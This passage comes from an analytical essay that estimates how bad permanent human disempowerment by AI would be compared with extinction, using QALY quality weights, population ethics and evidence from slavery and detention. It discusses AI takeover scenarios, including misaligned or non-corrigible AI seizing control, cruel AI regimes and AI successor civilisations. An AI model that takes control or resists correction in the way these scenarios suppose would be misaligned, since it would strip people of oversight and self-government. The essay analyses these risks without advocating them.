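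If we take those answers at face value, people value extra centuries much less than a plain sum of QALYs implies. A common way to represent this is to value a life of Q QALYs at Q^(1 − γ), where a higher γ means extra years lose value faster. Bostrom uses a γ of 0.26, from health economics research, which shrinks the ratio from −16.5 to −7.3. But someone with that γ would still accept a 50% chance of death for a 50% chance of 1,400 years of life. A person who refuses has a γ above about 0.8, and at 0.8 the ratio is only −0.8. The gain from very long lives under a bad regime could therefore be about a twentieth of what the plain sum gives.

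Haggstrom thinks nobody should take such a gamble unless a solid majority of the world's population agrees, and notes that Bostrom does not discuss this. Requiring consent limits what people may do with a loss ratio but does not change the ratio.

Bostrom presents the person-affecting view as one perspective among several, leaves the interests of future generations for later work, and says that his analysis does not support any particular policy on its own. He has told critics that he does not endorse the view as a complete account of ethics, but thinks it could be part of a more plausible one. That is a fair defence of studying the view, but it also means that nobody should treat 97% as an acceptable level of risk.

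Another objection concerns a footnote where Bostrom says that the probability of doom could also stand for the expected fraction of people who die. In the simple model, a 97% chance that everyone dies is then equivalent to the certain death of 97% of people. Critics find it monstrous to plan to kill 97% of humanity for the benefit of the rest, and argue that the gamble is even worse because it will probably leave no descendants. Bostrom replies that killing a random part of the population may differ morally from allowing technology to advance, even if the expected results are the same. He also notes that the simple model ignores how benefits are shared.

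The reply addresses the morality of the two acts but doesn't answer the point about descendants. Counting only existing people gives the same value to a catastrophe with a few survivors and a gamble that leaves the same expected number alive, even though the difference between them might amount to most of human history if the survivors could rebuild.

### Counting everyone who would ever live

The total view includes those descendants. If 8 billion people were alive at any time over the next million years, that would be 8,000 trillion life-years. Extinction today would take 320 billion life-years from people now alive, or 0.004% of the total loss.

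The ratio then depends mostly on how many people could live later. *Beyond Existential Risk* estimates that a spacefaring civilisation could reach roughly 10²² star systems. Suppose an AI regime treats people very well but keeps them on Earth, while a free humanity would have settled 1,000 star systems with Earth-sized populations. The loss ratio is 0.999, even if everyone on Earth has a quality weight of 1. If a free humanity had only a 10% chance of settling those systems and would otherwise have stayed on Earth, the ratio is still 0.99.

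If the same regime gives each person now alive 1,400 years of life in full health, the ratio on a person-affecting count, measured against today's prospects, is 1 − 1,400/40, or −34. The regime is an enormous gain on this count but almost as bad as extinction on the total view.

### Are futures either near-worthless or near-best?

Some people who take the total view consider disempowerment close to extinction in value because they accept a more general claim, which *Beyond Existential Risk* calls Dichotomy. According to this claim, the value that intelligent life originating with humans adds to the universe is very likely to fall into one of two clusters, one near zero and one very high, and no one can bring about a future outside them.

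If Dichotomy is true and disempowerment rules out the high cluster, the loss ratio must be close to 1. The essay's example is an AI that takes over, creates a future of almost no value, and keeps some humans alive much as people conserve giant pandas. But disempowerment might not rule out the high cluster, since the rulers might want something very good. Under Dichotomy, the loss ratio would then depend mostly on how likely free and disempowered futures are to reach the high cluster. If free futures always reached it and disempowered ones reached it 20% of the time, the ratio would be about 0.8.

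One argument for Dichotomy is that good societies tend to improve. A civilisation that achieves 1% of the possible value might learn what is right and reach 90%, while a worse one would fall towards zero value. *Beyond Existential Risk* objects that people can learn what is good without caring about it. A dictator who feared being persuaded could also arrange never to hear the arguments.

A ruler with a whole galaxy and even a weak wish to do good might spend nearly all of it on doing good, because people soon run out of useful things to buy for themselves. But according to the essay, some selfish wishes have no such limit, such as a desire to collect star systems. Moral wishes can also be mistaken, and a devout ruler might fill the galaxy with temples. These objections are convincing for dictatorships, where one person's character decides so much.

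Another argument relies on total value having a ceiling. A society of 100 billion happy and free people, living in peace on an unspoiled Earth or beyond it, seems to have a large share of all possible value. If so, most futures in which humanity survives could come close to the ceiling. Under this version of Dichotomy, a comfortable population under AI rule could come close too, and its loss ratio would then be small, unless losing control of its future destroys much of that value.

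*Beyond Existential Risk* raises three problems with the ceiling. It would have to be low enough for most futures to approach it, but high enough that humanity has not already reached it. It would also make the value of helping people today depend on how well distant aliens are doing. Finally, badness does not seem to have a matching floor, since a hell with ten times as many victims seems about ten times as bad. With a ceiling and no floor, even a tiny chance of a hell that filled the reachable universe could make the expected value of human survival negative, and the loss ratio would no longer be meaningful.

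The remaining argument is that the best use of resources might be thousands of times better than nearly any other likely use. If pleasure were all that mattered, for instance, the best use might be an unknown kind of computer that produced pleasure very efficiently, and a society that made anything else would be almost worthless by comparison. Some people report a few experiences far more intense than all their others. In one survey, over half the respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as the next. But the sensation of light, sound or weight grows much more slowly than its physical cause, and the same may be true of pleasure. *Beyond Existential Risk* leaves open whether the best use of resources is that much better than the rest.

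Even if this last argument succeeds, it lowers the value of free futures as well as disempowered ones. Suppose the best use of resources is worth 100 and every other use is worth almost nothing. If a free humanity had a 10% chance of finding and choosing the best use, V0 would be about 10. If AI rulers had a 5% chance, VD would be about 5, and the loss ratio would be 0.5. The ratio approaches 1 only if disempowerment removes nearly all of the chance a free humanity would have had.

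*Beyond Existential Risk* also objects to Dichotomy as a whole. Different groups may divide up the universe, and some may use their share well and others badly, which would produce values in between. The loss from disempowerment would then depend partly on the share humans kept. If they kept a tenth of the resources that a free humanity would have had and used them as well, while the rest went to waste, the loss ratio would be 0.9.

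The other objection is that nobody knows whether Dichotomy is true, and averaging a view where futures fall into two clusters of value with one where they are spread more evenly leaves many futures in the middle. This could fail if the best futures are so much better when Dichotomy is true that they dominate the average. The essay replies that there is no agreed way to compare amounts of value between moral theories, and that the comparisons that would make Dichotomy dominate would also let ever more extreme theories dominate. Its overall case is strong enough that disempowerment alone doesn't justify assuming a loss ratio near 1.

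### A civilisation of AI minds

So far we have counted only human value in the disempowered future. If AI systems can be conscious and have good lives, a total view that counts every mind has to include them. An asteroid that killed everyone would leave nobody to build a civilisation, but after a takeover, AI systems might build one that spread across the galaxy and contained enormous numbers of flourishing minds. Some utilitarians argue that preferring a human civilisation to an equally happy one of AI minds is only a bias towards our own species. They compare AI succession to each generation dying and leaving the world to new people.

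One reply is that the AI civilisation's value is in doubt, because the systems might have no experiences at all or might fill the universe with things that benefit nobody. Another is that human values are our only guide to what is good, and AI systems may not share them. Defenders answer that this takes the human point of view for granted, and that without evidence an AI civilisation is as likely to be better than a human one as worse. But not knowing which would be better does not make their expected values equal. A 50% chance that AI systems feel nothing would by itself halve the expected value of their happiness. The comparison with human generations is also weaker than it looks, because parents usually pass on much of what they care about, and nobody yet knows how to ensure that AI systems would inherit it.

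An analyst who counts AI minds must also say which kind of extinction is the benchmark. If a free human future is worth 100, an AI civilisation 40, and the humans who survive under it 5, then the disempowered future is worth 45. Compared with extinction by asteroid, which leaves nothing, the loss ratio is (100 − 45)/100, or 0.55. Extinction caused by the same AI systems would still leave their civilisation, worth 40, so the ratio becomes (100 − 45)/(100 − 40), or about 0.92. The loss from disempowerment is 55 in both cases, and the ratio is higher in the second only because extinction is less bad.

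Counting only human QALYs is still defensible if the purpose is to measure what humans lose. Even people who welcome AI successors generally agree that human extinction would be a disaster for those alive at the time. But this count doesn't measure everything that matters on the total view.

### What economists have counted after an AI takeover

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) calculate human welfare under several kinds of AI takeover. They consider AI that can do all economically valuable work better than humans. In their model, a takeover means that AI makes the most important decisions and humans can no longer interfere. The outcome depends on whether the AI is aligned, meaning its goals match long-run human flourishing, and whether it is corrigible, meaning it will correct those goals when they turn out to be wrong. The table shows which outcomes leave any humans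 alive.

| After the takeover | Do people survive? | How the model values it |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned and corrigible AI | Yes, indefinitely | Above a future with no takeover |
| AI misaligned from the start | No | Zero, with extinction at once |
| AI aligned at first but not corrigible | Until some later date | Welfare up to that date, then zero |
| AI that ignores growing side effects of economic growth | For a time, with eventual extinction certain | Welfare weighted by the chance of still being alive |
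| AI that stops working | Perhaps, in a much poorer world | No separate value |
| Permanent disempowerment under bad AI rule | Yes | No separate value |

Growiec and Prettner define doom as human extinction or permanent disempowerment, and mention a future in which humans live like zoo animals. But in their welfare calculations, they treat every failure as extinction. Using their results for a failure that people survive would therefore give it a loss ratio of 1 without argument.

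Their tolerable risks are also far lower than Bostrom's. They compare yearly economic growth of 1.75% without a takeover with growth of 5% to 40% under aligned AI, and leave out longer lives. The result depends heavily on how fast extra consumption loses its value. With 30% growth, a discount rate of 3% and what they consider a realistic aversion to risk, they would accept only about a 1 in 100,000 chance of immediate extinction, because people who are already fairly well off would gain almost nothing from explosive growth. With a lower aversion to risk, which lets the value of consumption rise without limit, those people would gain a great deal, and the acceptable chance rises to about 45%.

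The successful outcome is also a form of disempowerment, since humans have permanently lost control. The same thresholds give its loss ratio. If people would accept a 45% chance of extinction to get aligned AI rule, that future must be worth about 1/0.55, or 1.8, times the future without a takeover, so the ratio is about −0.8. With the more realistic aversion to risk, it is about −0.00001. Neither figure includes any cost for the loss of control, because welfare in the model depends only on consumption and survival. Growiec and Prettner list the loss of agency and purpose among the side effects of AI rule, but only as something that might eventually threaten humanity's existence.

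## Quality weights from health economics, and states worse than death

Health economists find quality weights by asking people what they would give up to avoid a condition. Respondents choose between living with the condition and a healthier life that is shorter or riskier, and researchers adjust the terms until respondents find the two equally good. These methods aren't restricted to illness, so researchers could describe life under a permanent dictatorship and ask the same questions about it.

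### Giving up years, or accepting a risk of death

In a time trade-off, a respondent compares living with a condition for a fixed period, usually ten years, and then dying, with a shorter life in full health. In *Self-esteem in patients with venous thromboembolism predicts time trade-off values*, patients first compared the condition with no healthy time and with the whole period in perfect health. The interviewer then kept halving the remaining range to find the point where the patient could not choose. In an example from *Patient and general population values for luminal and perianal fistulising Crohn's disease*, someone would give up 2 of 10 years to regain full health. That person values 8 healthy years as much as 10 with the condition, so the weight is 8/10, or 0.8.

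For a political condition, the choice might be between ten years under a surveillance dictatorship and fewer years in a free country, in equally good health. If seven free years seem just as good, the dictatorship has a weight of 0.7.

A standard gamble uses risk instead of time. The respondent chooses between ten years with the condition for certain and a treatment that gives ten years in full health with probability p but otherwise kills them immediately. If they value the two options equally when p is 0.9, the weight is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.

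A standard gamble can measure the loss ratio, L, directly. Suppose humanity faces certain disempowerment but could take an action that would either restore the baseline future or cause extinction. Someone who would accept at most a 30% risk of extinction values the disempowered future at 0.7 × V0, so their L is 0.3.

*Individual differences in the use of the response scale* explains that attitudes to risk also affect answers to standard gambles, and attitudes to time affect answers to time trade-offs. A person who hates gambling with their life will accept only a small risk of death to cure a condition, which makes the condition look milder than it is. Someone who cares less about later years will give up the last few too easily. If that person discounts the future at 3% a year and gives up the last two of ten years, they lose only about 18% of the total value, so the weight should be 0.82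 instead of 0.8. An analyst who uses 0.8 and then discounts the QALYs at 3% counts the same impatience twice.

Many people also refuse to give up any time alive to avoid a mild condition. This is a serious problem for valuing comfortable AI rule. A respondent might care about self-government but not enough to die a month sooner for it, and the survey would record a weight of 1, as if nothing were lost. If the true weight were 0.99, people now alive would lose 3.2 billion QALYs over their remaining 320 billion life-years, although the loss ratio would still be only 0.01.

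### What the standard questionnaire leaves out

Interviewing people about every possible condition would take too long, so NICE relies on the EQ-5D questionnaire and a formula called a value set. The current version, EQ-5D-5L, asks five questions about physical and mental health, each with five possible answers ranging from no problems to extreme problems, which allows 3,125 combinations. Rowen and colleagues (2026), in *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L*, interviewed 1,200 adults, who each valued ten combinations by time trade-off. The interviews covered 102 combinations, and a statistical model estimated values for the rest. NICE adopted this value set on 27 August 2026.

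A typical value set starts at 1 and subtracts an amount for each problem. Roudijk reports in *EQ-5D-5L Value Set Summaries* that the Danish set subtracts 0.191 for moderate anxiety or depression and 0.430 for severe. Someone with no other problems would score 0.81 with moderate anxiety or depression and 0.57 with severe. Under the Ethiopian set, the same answers give about 0.92 and 0.70.

Repression could therefore lower a physically healthy person's score mainly by causing fear and despair. None of the questions covers freedom of speech, arbitrary arrest, or the ability to remove rulers. The question about usual activities might detect a ban on someone's work, but after enough years that work would no longer be a usual activity. People who have stopped wanting what the regime forbids could also report no distress.

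Social conditions do affect EQ-5D scores when they affect health. Cheng, Li and Thakumar (2026), in *EQ-5D population norms for England*, found a gap of 0.068 between the average scores of adults in the most and least deprived areas. A regime that made its subjects poor and ill would lower their scores in the same way. But 44.6% of adults in the 2017 survey reported no problems on any question, so they received the maximum score regardless of what else in their lives was missing or could improve.

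The average score in that survey was 0.891 on the new UK value set, so 0.9 is a reasonable baseline for health. An analyst who widens the scale to include freedom has to rescore the baseline, because most people already have little influence and should lose points for that now as well as under the regime.

### Questionnaires that cover more than health

ICECAP-A, a questionnaire for adults, measures what people are able to have and do in five areas of life: stability, attachment to other people, autonomy, achievement and enjoyment. A political prisoner would lose points on the autonomy question, which is about how independent a person can be, and probably on the other four as well. But the questionnaire has no question about whether people have any say over who rules them, and a comfortable subject of AI rule could truthfully claim to be completely independent in daily life.

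A score of 1 on ICECAP-A means full capability in all five areas, and 0 means no capability in any. Death has no place on the scale, so a score of 0.6 is not a quality weight of 0.6. To convert it, an analyst needs to know which score is as good as being dead. If s is a person's score, d is the score of a life only as good as being dead, and f is the score in full health, a simple conversion is:

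**q = (s − d) / (f − d)**

If f is 1 and d is 0.2, a score of 0.6 becomes a weight of 0.5, and a score of 0.1 becomes a weight of −0.125. The value of d and the assumption that every point on the scale is worth the same each need separate evidence.

Another questionnaire, EQ-HWB (EQ Health and Wellbeing), has 25 questions, with a short version of nine. Besides physical and emotional problems, the short version asks about loneliness, exhaustion, trouble thinking clearly and a lack of control over day-to-day life. Someone in perfect health whose guards planned every hour of the day should therefore score below 1. Researchers have valued the short version by time trade-off, so death is at 0 on its scale, as it is for EQ-5D. But a score of 1 means something different on each questionnaire, so an analyst who scores the baseline with one and the regime with the other could mistake the change of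 questionnaire for a loss of wellbeing. The short version also asks only about control over daily life, which is much less than a share of control over civilisation.

Wellbeing-adjusted life years, or WELLBYs, are based on how people rate their lives overall. One WELLBY is one point of life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, for one person for one year. People decide for themselves what matters, so their ratings may or may not reflect how free they are. People who fear that the authorities will read the survey may also hide how much they miss their freedom.

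The conversion formula also works for life satisfaction, but the result depends heavily on d. Suppose people in full health typically report 8. If d, the score for a life as good as dead, is 1, then a score of 3 has a weight of 0.29, but if d is 4, the weight is −0.25. Two analysts could therefore agree on how satisfied people are under a regime but disagree about whether extinction would be better.

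Changing the value set can matter a great deal, even when the five areas of health stay the same. NICE's *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026) reports an analysis of 39 past decisions about medicines using the new UK set instead of the old one. The cost per QALY fell by a median of 12% for cancer medicines. It rose by 59% for medicines that treat other conditions without extending life, so these seemed to produce about 37% fewer QALYs. OHE's *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set* explains that the new set gives higher weights on average and squeezes mild and moderate problems into a narrower range. Losses of quality therefore count for less relative to losses of life. A similar squeeze would cut the loss ratio for the same mild regime from 0.3 to about 0.19.

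### How surveys find weights below 0

Some respondents would rather die at once than live with a condition for ten years. An ordinary time trade-off can't measure how much worse than death they find it, because they have already given up all ten years.

Interviewers solve this by adding healthy years to both lives, which gives respondents something more to give up. Devlin, Buckingham and colleagues (2010), in *A comparison of alternative variants of the lead and lag time TTO*, study versions that place this extra time before the condition or after it. In the version that most recent value sets use, one life consists of ten healthy years followed by ten years with the condition. The other consists of x healthy years and then death. If the two seem equally good, the weight is:

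**q = (x − 10) / 10**

A respondent who chooses six healthy years has given up four of the ten healthy years to avoid ten bad ones, so the weight is −0.4. The lowest possible answer is zero healthy years, which gives −1. A respondent who thinks the condition is worse than that has no healthy years left to give up. If the condition lasted only five years after the ten healthy ones, an answer of zero would give −2. The lowest possible weight therefore depends on the lengths of time in the question.

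The 1990s interviews behind the original UK value set handled conditions worse than death differently from other conditions, and Cheng and colleagues note that this has raised doubts about comparing weights on either side of 0. For conditions worse than death, respondents chose between immediate death and ten years that began with the condition and ended in full health. If someone needed five healthy years to make up for five bad ones, each bad year cancelled a healthy one, and the weight was −1. If someone needed nine years and nine months to make up for three bad months, the weight was −39. The researchers rescaled the answers so that none could go below −1, which turned −1 into −0.5 and −39 into −0.975. They did this because a handful of answers near −39 would have dominated the average, though some of those answers may have been sincere judgments about agony.

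### Why the lowest weights differ

In *How Far Have We Come With EQ-5D-5L Value Sets?*, Thakumar, Kennedy-Martin and colleagues report that researchers had produced 55 EQ-5D-5L value sets by May 2025, and that 87.3% of them followed the same standard protocol. The table shows that the lowest weights, for someone with the most severe problems on all five questions, still vary widely. The US figure comes from *Psychometric properties of the PROMIS Preference score (PROPr)*, the Hungarian one from *A head-to-head comparison of the EQ-5D-5L and 15D descriptive systems*, and the Slovenian one from *Assessing the reliability and validity of the Slovenian version*, a study of diabetes patients. The last column gives the loss ratio if a regime kept everyone in that condition, assuming a baseline weight of 0.9 and no change in population or lifespan.

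| Value set | Lowest weight | Loss ratio |
|---|---|---|
| England, five-answer version | −0.285 | 1.32 |
| UK, new | −0.567 | 1.63 |
| United States | −0.573 | 1.64 |
| UK, original three-answer version | −0.594 | 1.66 |
| Ethiopia | −0.718 | 1.80 |
| Denmark | −0.757 | 1.84 |
| Hungary | −0.848 | 1.94 |
| Taiwan | −1.026 | 2.14 |
| Slovenia | −1.09 | 2.21 |

People in different countries may well view severe illness differently, but that cannot explain all of the spread, because the English and new UK studies surveyed overlapping populations and one lowest weight is still about twice as far below 0 as the other. *Valuing health-related quality of life* reports that only 5.1% of combinations in the English set are worse than death, compared with over a third in the original UK set. NICE never recommended the English set, because an independent review had raised concerns about its data and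 statistical model, though researchers still dispute the review's findings.

The weights also depend on how the statistical model treats answers at the −1 limit. *Valuation of the EQ-5D-5L in Taiwan* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2018) reports that about 13% of all answers were exactly −1. Its model assumed that these respondents might have gone lower if the interview had allowed it. The average answer for the worst condition was −0.739, but the model put its weight at −1.026. Roudijk reports similar models for Denmark and Ethiopia. For the worst condition, the average Danish answer was −0.480 and the modelled weight was −0.757, while the average Ethiopian answer was −0.737 and the modelled weight was −0.718. Ethiopians judged the condition more harshly than Danes in the interviews, but Ethiopia's official weight is milder.

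Answers also vary with age within a country. A UK analysis covered in the review *Preferences for health-related quality of life* found that people rated severe conditions less negatively up to the age of about 40 to 45, and more negatively after that, particularly over 70. So the average weight for a torture regime could change as a population aged, even if no individual's opinion changed.

These numbers describe severe illness, and either the interview itself or the researchers' rescaling kept every answer at −1 or above, so none of them is a limit on how bad life can be. An analyst who gives life under a torture regime a weight of about −0.6 because the UK scale ends there is assuming that no torture is worse than the worst state a health questionnaire can describe.

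### When surviving is worse than extinction

If the average weight is negative, every year of survival adds to the loss. A regime that keeps 8 billion people at a weight of −0.3 produces −2.4 billion QALYs a year. After 120 years the total is −288 billion, as large as the loss that people now alive would suffer from extinction.

Whether the loss ratio also grows depends on how long a free humanity would have lasted. If it would have lasted just as long as the regime, with the same population at a quality weight of 0.9, the ratio stays at 1.33 because both totals grow in proportion. But a regime with total surveillance might prevent wars and pandemics that would eventually have destroyed a free society. If the free future would have lasted 120 years and the regime lasts 1,200, the ratio is 1 + (0.3 × 1,200)/(0.9 × 120), or about 4.3. Preventing extinction is normally an advantage, but here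 it increases the loss because it prolongs a state worse than death.

Bostrom's model cannot represent a regime with a negative quality weight because it allows only positive weights. A single average can also hide a moral disagreement, since some people think suffering counts for more than an equal amount of happiness. An analyst can represent their view by multiplying every negative QALY by a factor k. Suppose a regime keeps 80% of people at a quality weight of 0.6 and 20% at −0.5. Each year then contains 0.48 positive QALYs and 0.10 negative QALYs per person, so the future is better than extinction only if k is below 4.8.

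The multiplier k on scores below 0 should also apply to the baseline. In the 2017 English survey, 1.2% of adults scored below 0 on the new UK value set, and the lowest score was −0.523. Even if all of them had scored that low, k would have to exceed about 140 to make the average negative. This is some reassurance about ordinary life in a rich country, but the survey covered neither people in institutions nor animals, and a questionnaire about health today can miss short periods of agony in otherwise good lives.

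Some people reject any finite k. They would not accept a week of the worst possible torture for any amount of happiness, and they think a perfectly rational, self-interested person would refuse too. Their opponents point out that everyone accepts tiny risks of terrible outcomes for small benefits, and argue that a large enough benefit could therefore justify the outcome itself. The usual example is a small risk of death. This doesn't settle the question about torture, because death takes away good experiences without necessarily adding suffering. But people also drive to the cinema despite a minute risk of burning to death in a crash, and few of them behave as though no benefit could outweigh any chance of agony.

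The case for giving priority to preventing vast suffering also rests on what the future might contain. A civilisation that spread through space could hold far more minds than have ever lived. Rulers indifferent to suffering might create it as a by-product, and rulers in conflict might threaten to create it to extort concessions. Factory farming shows that suffering can grow enormously even in societies where few people want it. Each scenario may be unlikely, but there are many, so the chance that at least one happens could be considerable.

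Those who expect most surviving futures to be worth living reply that far more people want happiness than suffering. The largest amounts of either would probably come from deliberate effort, so very good futures should outweigh very bad ones in the average. This argument is reasonable for free futures but weaker for disempowered ones, where the people who want human happiness are no longer in charge. Nesov's mildly kind AI systems would still provide lives worth living. The average weight would fall below 0 only if the rulers had a reason to cause suffering or a use for something that causes it.

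A cruel regime can dominate the calculation even if it is unlikely. Suppose disempowerment has a 95% chance of producing a regime with a weight of 0.6 and a 5% chance of producing one with a weight of −0.6 that keeps twenty times as many people alive for just as long. Relative to the smaller population, the expected value is 0.95 × 0.6 − 0.05 × 20 × 0.6 = −0.03, which is very slightly worse than extinction at 0. This result depends almost entirely on the 5% probability and the factor of twenty, which surveys of quality weights cannot supply.

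### Assumptions that fail at this scale

A QALY calculation treats value as proportional to time. On this assumption, someone who would give up two years out of ten to avoid a condition should also give up 280 out of 1,400. The standard interviews cover ten years of life, so they give no evidence about lives that last for centuries.

The calculation also gives a condition the same weight however long it lasts. Many people would put up with a month of constant nausea to live the years after it, but would rather die than have it for twenty years. Disempowerment could become worse over time in the same way, or people could get used to it. Its permanence may also be part of the harm. A time trade-off cannot easily measure this, because it compares two possible lives and leaves out what happens to anyone after the respondent dies.

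Value sets come from questions about the respondent's own health, and OHE points out that people may answer differently when they consider society as a whole. In studies of end-of-life care, many people would prioritise improving patients' quality of life over extending their lives, while the new UK value set tends to favour treatments that extend life. A survey on disempowerment could have the same problem. A parent might rate their own comfortable life under AI rule at 0.95, yet be horrified at the idea of all future generations living that way.

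Adding up QALYs across people also assumes that their answers are comparable. If one person would give up two of ten years to avoid a condition and another would give up five, the second may suffer more from it or may value a long life less. Cheng and colleagues mention recent critics who doubt that such answers can be compared or added across people. The problem affects every QALY calculation, but a health service can at least apply the same imperfect scale to many similar decisions, while a comparison of disempowerment with extinction uses it once, for the whole species.

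Respondents also have to be able to imagine the condition. In *Health-related quality of life anticipated with different management strategies*, researchers tried to use an ordinary time trade-off for febrile neutropenia, a fever with a low white blood cell count that often follows chemotherapy. People in the pilot could not make sense of the question because the illness is so short, so the researchers had to ask how much of a remaining lifetime they would give up for a different treatment. Centuries of rule by AI may instead be too long for the method.

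### What people inside a condition think of it

Most value sets reflect the opinions of people who do not have the conditions they are judging. Of the 51 studies that Thakumar and colleagues found, 46 surveyed the general public and five surveyed patients. Patients and the public can disagree. *Health Values of Hospitalized Patients 80 Years or Older* (Tsevat and colleagues, 1998) is the source of Bostrom's example of old patients who would give up very little time for excellent health. On average, they valued a year in their current health as much as 9.7 months in excellent health, a weight of 0.81, although under a third described their quality of life as very good or excellent.

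The researchers also asked the people who would make decisions for the patients, mostly relatives, to guess the patients' answers. Their guesses were about 0.05 too low on the scale, because they expected the patients to give up more time than the patients actually would. If outsiders misjudge disempowerment by the same amount and in the same direction, a weight of 0.6 should be 0.65, and with a baseline of 0.9 the loss ratio falls from 0.33 to 0.28.

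That correction is modest, and the comparison behind it is loose. The guesses came from people who knew the patients well, so strangers might do worse. Patients near the end of life may also want more time for reasons that have little to do with how good that time is, and illness, unlike disempowerment, does not involve a ruler who could treat them differently. The direction of the error still matters, because nobody has experienced permanent disempowerment and every survey about it would be a survey of outsiders. The closest available insiders are people who have lived for years under someone else's control.

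## Evidence from prison, slavery and dictatorship

Slaves, prisoners and subjects of dictatorships often suffer violence, hunger or poverty as well as a loss of freedom, so an estimate of the total harm does not show how much of it comes from losing freedom.

### What the Home Office counted as the harm of slavery

In a study for the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, Reed, Roe and colleagues (2018), in *The economic and social costs of modern slavery*, estimated what trafficking, servitude and forced labour cost the UK. For each harm to victims they multiplied four numbers:

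**likelihood × loss of quality × duration × value of a healthy year**

The first three give the QALYs lost, and the fourth, about £70,000, converts them into money. Most of the estimates of lost quality come from the Global Burden of Disease study, an international project that rates how much illnesses and injuries damage health.

Household crime surveys rarely reach victims of slavery, and Reed and colleagues had ethical concerns about questioning victims directly. They instead asked 17 support workers and four police officers to describe typical cases, and used the median answers. By these estimates, labour or sexual exploitation usually lasts nine months and domestic servitude two years. The table shows the main harms apart from injuries.

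| Harm | Loss of quality | Listed duration | Likelihood in labour exploitation | Likelihood in sexual exploitation | Likelihood in domestic servitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear | 3.0% | 1.25 years | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Anxiety | 13.3% | 3 years | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Depression | 39.6% | 5 years | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Alcohol dependency | 37.3% | 5 years | 28% | 5% | 5% |
| Drug dependency | 47.9% | 5 years | 5% | 5% | 1% |
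| Malnutrition | 12.8% | 4.5 months | 100% | 100% | 88% |
| Back pain | 5.4% | 12 weeks | 75% | 88% | 75% |
| Miscarriage | 71.0% | 1 week | 0% | 25% | 0% |

Reed and colleagues assumed that the emotional harms and dependencies last throughout the exploitation and for the listed duration afterwards. They also counted sexually transmitted infections, including HIV, as a 13.6% loss lasting 30 years.

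To estimate injuries, Reed and colleagues combined the interviewees' estimates of violent and sexual offences with crime survey data on how often such offences cause bruises, fractures and other wounds. On these estimates, a typical victim of sexual exploitation suffers 388 rapes and 117 minor bruises in nine months. Each bruise takes away 2.6% of quality of life for ten and a half days. A victim would have four or five bruises at any time, and because the researchers added the losses from overlapping injuries, minor bruising alone takes away 11.6% of quality of life.

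The physical and emotional harms come to £271,190 per victim, or nearly four QALYs. Most of this loss comes after release. Before discounting, a victim of labour exploitation loses about 3.6 QALYs to fear, anxiety, depression and dependency, only 0.5 of them during the nine months of captivity. It would therefore be a mistake to divide the whole loss by the time spent in captivity. For labour exploitation, that would give 3.8 QALYs over nine months, or about 5.1 a year, which implies an absurd weight of −4.1.

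A weight for life in captivity should include only the harms present at the time. Fear, anxiety and depression take away 0.03 + 0.133 + 0.396 = 0.559, which leaves a weight of 0.44. If each condition instead took away a share of the quality the others left, the weight would be 0.51. If we add the average burden of dependency and assume that malnutrition and back pain also last throughout captivity, the weight for labour exploitation falls from 0.44 to 0.14.

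None of these numbers includes liberty. Reed and colleagues say that their QALYs cannot capture freedom, autonomy or relationships. The closest they come is a separate estimate for lost time, which values each hour when victims would not have been working at £5.54, a figure transport planners use for travel time. At 24 hours a day, this comes to about £48,500 a year, or 0.69 of a healthy year valued at £70,000. Lost time alone would imply a weight of 0.31, and adding fear, anxiety and depression would lower it to −0.25.

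That negative weight deserves little trust. It relies on what people would pay for a shorter journey, which is poor evidence of how much they value freedom. It also counts every hour in captivity as wasted, including sleep, and people under a mild dictatorship would keep most of their time for themselves.

The 0.44 weight is weak too, because it depends on the impressions of 21 people who may have remembered the worst cases best. Their estimates of how many victims of labour exploitation become depressed ranged from 42% to 100%. Using the mean answers instead of the medians raises the weight to 0.51.

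### The same harms with measured rates of depression

In an EU report, *Study on the economic, social and human costs of trafficking*, Walby, Bell and colleagues (2020) replaced some of these impressions with data from survivors. They used the same losses of quality for fear and depression, and added post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), to which they applied the loss for moderate anxiety. They assumed that all victims felt fear, but took the rates of depression and PTSD from a survey that screened trafficking survivors in England.

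| Type of exploitation | Depression | PTSD | Implied weight in captivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | 29.4% | 31.5% | 0.81 |
| Domestic servitude | 53.9% | 58.5% | 0.68 |
| Sexual | 57.9% | 62.8% | 0.66 |

Each weight is 1 minus the average loss. For labour exploitation, the loss is 0.03 + 0.294 × 0.396 + 0.315 × 0.133, or about 0.19, which gives a weight of about 0.81. The published cost per victim implies a lower weight, about 0.73, perhaps because Walby and colleagues adjusted the rates for the age and sex of registered victims.

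The two studies assign the same loss to a case of depression and differ mostly in their estimates of how many victims have it. The measured rates are better evidence than the interviewees' figure of 100%, but each comes from only 38 to 54 people. The survivors had also already left captivity when surveyed, so their answers may not show how they felt while captive.

The cost estimates differ far more on physical harm. Walby and colleagues estimate that injuries cost each victim of sexual exploitation €114 in lost quality of life. The Home Office figure for all physical harm to such a victim is £41,420. The Home Office figure covers more conditions, but much of the gap comes from how repeated injuries are counted. Walby and colleagues had no data on them, so they counted each type of injury only once, which they acknowledge probably makes their figure too low.

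Most of the mental harm again comes after release. Using a survey of the general population, Walby and colleagues estimate that mental health problems persist for at least 2.7 years after threats, 10.6 years after physical violence and 17 years after sexual violence. They value these later problems at about €46,000 per victim, compared with €28,000 for emotional harm during captivity.

They also have no category for lost liberty. They count the economic output that adults would have produced rather than valuing the lost time, so a child's months in captivity add nothing to that count, although a child loses as much freedom as an adult.

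These estimates can help value a harsh regime that leaves many people frightened and depressed. They are almost no help in valuing comfortable AI rule, because any loss there would have to come from things both studies leave out.

### Ranking a day in jail against a burglary

Stevenson and Mayson asked people about confinement more directly in *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*. American courts can jail people who have not been convicted if the benefit to public safety outweighs the loss of liberty. To value that loss, the two researchers asked people to imagine both being in jail and being the victim of a crime. A typical question was whether they would rather spend a month in jail or be burgled. This method, called relative harm valuation, avoids asking how much people would pay, which depends on how much money they have.

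The median respondent considered a day in jail as bad as a burglary, three days as bad as a robbery, and a month as bad as an aggravated assault. Stevenson and Mayson's *Virtually No One is Dangerous Enough to Justify Jail*, published in The Appeal, adds that nearly a third of the sample had been incarcerated or had a loved one who had. Another third had similar experience of crime. The medians in both groups were almost the same as in the whole sample. This is some evidence that ignorance of jail did not produce the result, although having a loved one in jail is different from being there.

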